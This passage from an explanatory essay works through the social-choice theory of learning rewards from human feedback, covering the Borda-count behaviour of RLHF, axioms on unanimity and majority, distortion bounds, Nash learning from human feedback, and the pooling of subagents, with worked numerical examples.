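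At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise the developers could improve the fit by raising or lowering that answer's reward. Predicted wins rise with the reward, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which everyone always picks the answer they value more. The last two rows show the average win rates and the fitted rewards, with Z's reward set to zero.

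| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

X has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the chatbot learns to give answer Y, because Y beats Z in 90% of comparisons. If the developers left Z out, X would win. So the goal depends on which answers they happen to include. The Borda count avoids Arrow's theorem because its ranking of two options can depend on a third, as it does here.

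The Borda count also sets the units for comparing people's preferences, by treating everyone's middle choice as exactly halfway between their best and worst. It therefore doesn't reflect that most people value X more than three times as much as Y. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a college-advice chatbot learns not to mention grants for poorer students because most of its users are well off and find the information slightly annoying.

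Raters can also gain by lying. If some of those who like X best, making up slightly more than a tenth of all raters, claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate would fall below 60% and X would win.

The fitted ranking sometimes matches average utility, for example if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same bell curve for every answer. But no method can guarantee a match from such comparisons alone. Suppose everyone gets 0 from answer A, while half get 3 from answer B and half get −1, so B's average is 1. If B instead gave 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, its average would be −1, but people would still split evenly between A and B.

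Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted rewards to conversations in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless they were. They tested the rewards on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The reward fitted to all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a reward fitted only to the harmlessness data. They then fitted a range of possible scores to each answer and judged it by the low end of its range. This penalised answers on which the two kinds of rater would disagree. The change cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

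### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another must win more often. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that a reward can violate unanimity when it must be a weighted sum of an answer's features. This restriction lets developers score answers that nobody has compared.

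In a version of their example with concrete numbers, each answer has a length and a politeness, measured relative to answer C. Three quarters of people score answers by length plus three times politeness, and the rest only want answers to be short. (Ge and colleagues weight the two features equally for the majority, which wouldn't produce the ranking they need.)

| Answer | Length | Politeness | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
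|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.51 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.80 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, the majority because it is politer and the minority because it is shorter. But the fitted reward is about 0.71 times length plus 0.08 times politeness, so it ranks C above C′. Politeness gets little weight because length alone explains most of the choices among the other answers. The people agree for different reasons, like Mongin's cynics and sentimentalists, and a reward that blends their reasons can reverse a preference they all share.

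The fit also fails a majority condition, which requires the method to rank every pair the way a majority does if some allowed reward would produce that ranking. Here the majority's own scores would produce it, but the fitted ranking is different. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures can happen with any of the convex penalties developers commonly use to fit rewards, even if the developers know everyone's complete ranking.

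Their alternative scores each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring answer that some weighted sum of features could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This rule meets both conditions, and a computer can apply it quickly. In the example, it adopts the majority's ranking. However, if two groups each produce the same ranking, combining them can produce a different one. The rule also guarantees only an order, so an agent that has to weigh risks would need another way to decide how much better one answer is than another. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the restriction to weighted sums and examines what is lost by imposing the two conditions.

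### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how badly a method can serve people on average by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β controls how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If β is 5, they pick it 99% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

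Suppose a specialist answer is worth 1 to 19% of people and nothing to the rest, while a bland answer is worth 0.1 to everyone. The specialist answer has an average utility of 0.19, nearly twice the bland one's. But with β at 5, it wins only

0.19 × 98.9% + 0.81 × 37.8% = 49.4%

of comparisons. A method that follows the majority therefore chooses the bland answer and achieves about half the possible average.

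Now suppose that there are many bland answers and one specialist answer, and that the share of specialists makes every comparison exactly even. If each person compares only one pair, the data contain no clue to which answer is the specialist one, so any method finds it only by luck. As the bland answers' value shrinks toward zero, the distortion approaches

(β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

or about 2.5 when β is 5. This is the lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for every method in this setting.

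For large β, RLHF has at least about twice this distortion. If the chatbot must also stay close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the choice of one answer in a pair affects the choice of the other.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback stays close to the lower bound even with this requirement. It looks for a policy, possibly a random one, that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. When all three paintings are available, each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the method picks each with probability one third. When only two are available, it always picks the one the majority prefers. No single utility function can explain all these choices, so the method protects average utility but doesn't give the agent one consistent goal.

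### Agents made of smaller agents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) examines when smaller agents benefit from forming a larger one. Each member has its own probabilities for a set of outcomes, and the group pools these into a single distribution P. A member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the member assigns to it. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher when outcomes are drawn from P than from its own distribution.

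Suppose Alice and Bob each have a habit of choosing dinner at random, and the robot pools their habits with equal weights.

| How the robot chooses | Lasagne | Curry | Fish | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's habits | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 for Alice |
| Bob's habits | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.36 for Bob |
| Linear pooling | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 for each |
| Geometric pooling | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 for each |

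Linear pooling amounts to tossing a coin each night to decide whose habits the robot follows. This leaves both people worse off, because the robot serves each of them their least favourite dish more often. Geometric pooling makes both better off, because the robot cuts down on any dish that one of them rarely chooses and serves more lasagne.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that linear pooling can never make every member strictly better off. If H measures how spread out a distribution is (its entropy), and D is the relative entropy used earlier to compare forecasts, member *i*'s gain is

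H(P*ᵢ*) − H(P) − D(P, P*ᵢ*).

An average of several distributions is at least as spread out as the individual distributions are on average, and D is never negative. Under linear pooling, the weighted average of the members' gains is therefore at most zero, so the members can't all gain.

Geometric pooling can benefit everyone, as the dinner example shows, but not if there are only two outcomes. Suppose the robot can serve only lasagne or curry, and Alice chooses lasagne more often than Bob does. Pooling gives lasagne a probability between theirs, so the robot serves it less often than Alice would and more often than Bob would. Alice gains only if she chooses curry more than half the time, and Bob gains only if he chooses lasagne more than half the time. These conditions can't both hold, because Alice chooses lasagne more often than Bob.

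A geometric pool also has a single goal of the kind Harsanyi described. If each member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that member gives it, then the logarithm of the pool's probability is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. So the members still need weights, which here are the pooling weights.

This way of measuring utility suits a system whose probabilities describe what it tends to produce. It suits people less well when the probabilities are forecasts, since Alice may expect rain without wanting it. It can also credit a group with gains that its members could achieve without each other. If Alice had lasagne every night, her expected utility would be −0.11, which is higher than she gets from pooling with Bob.
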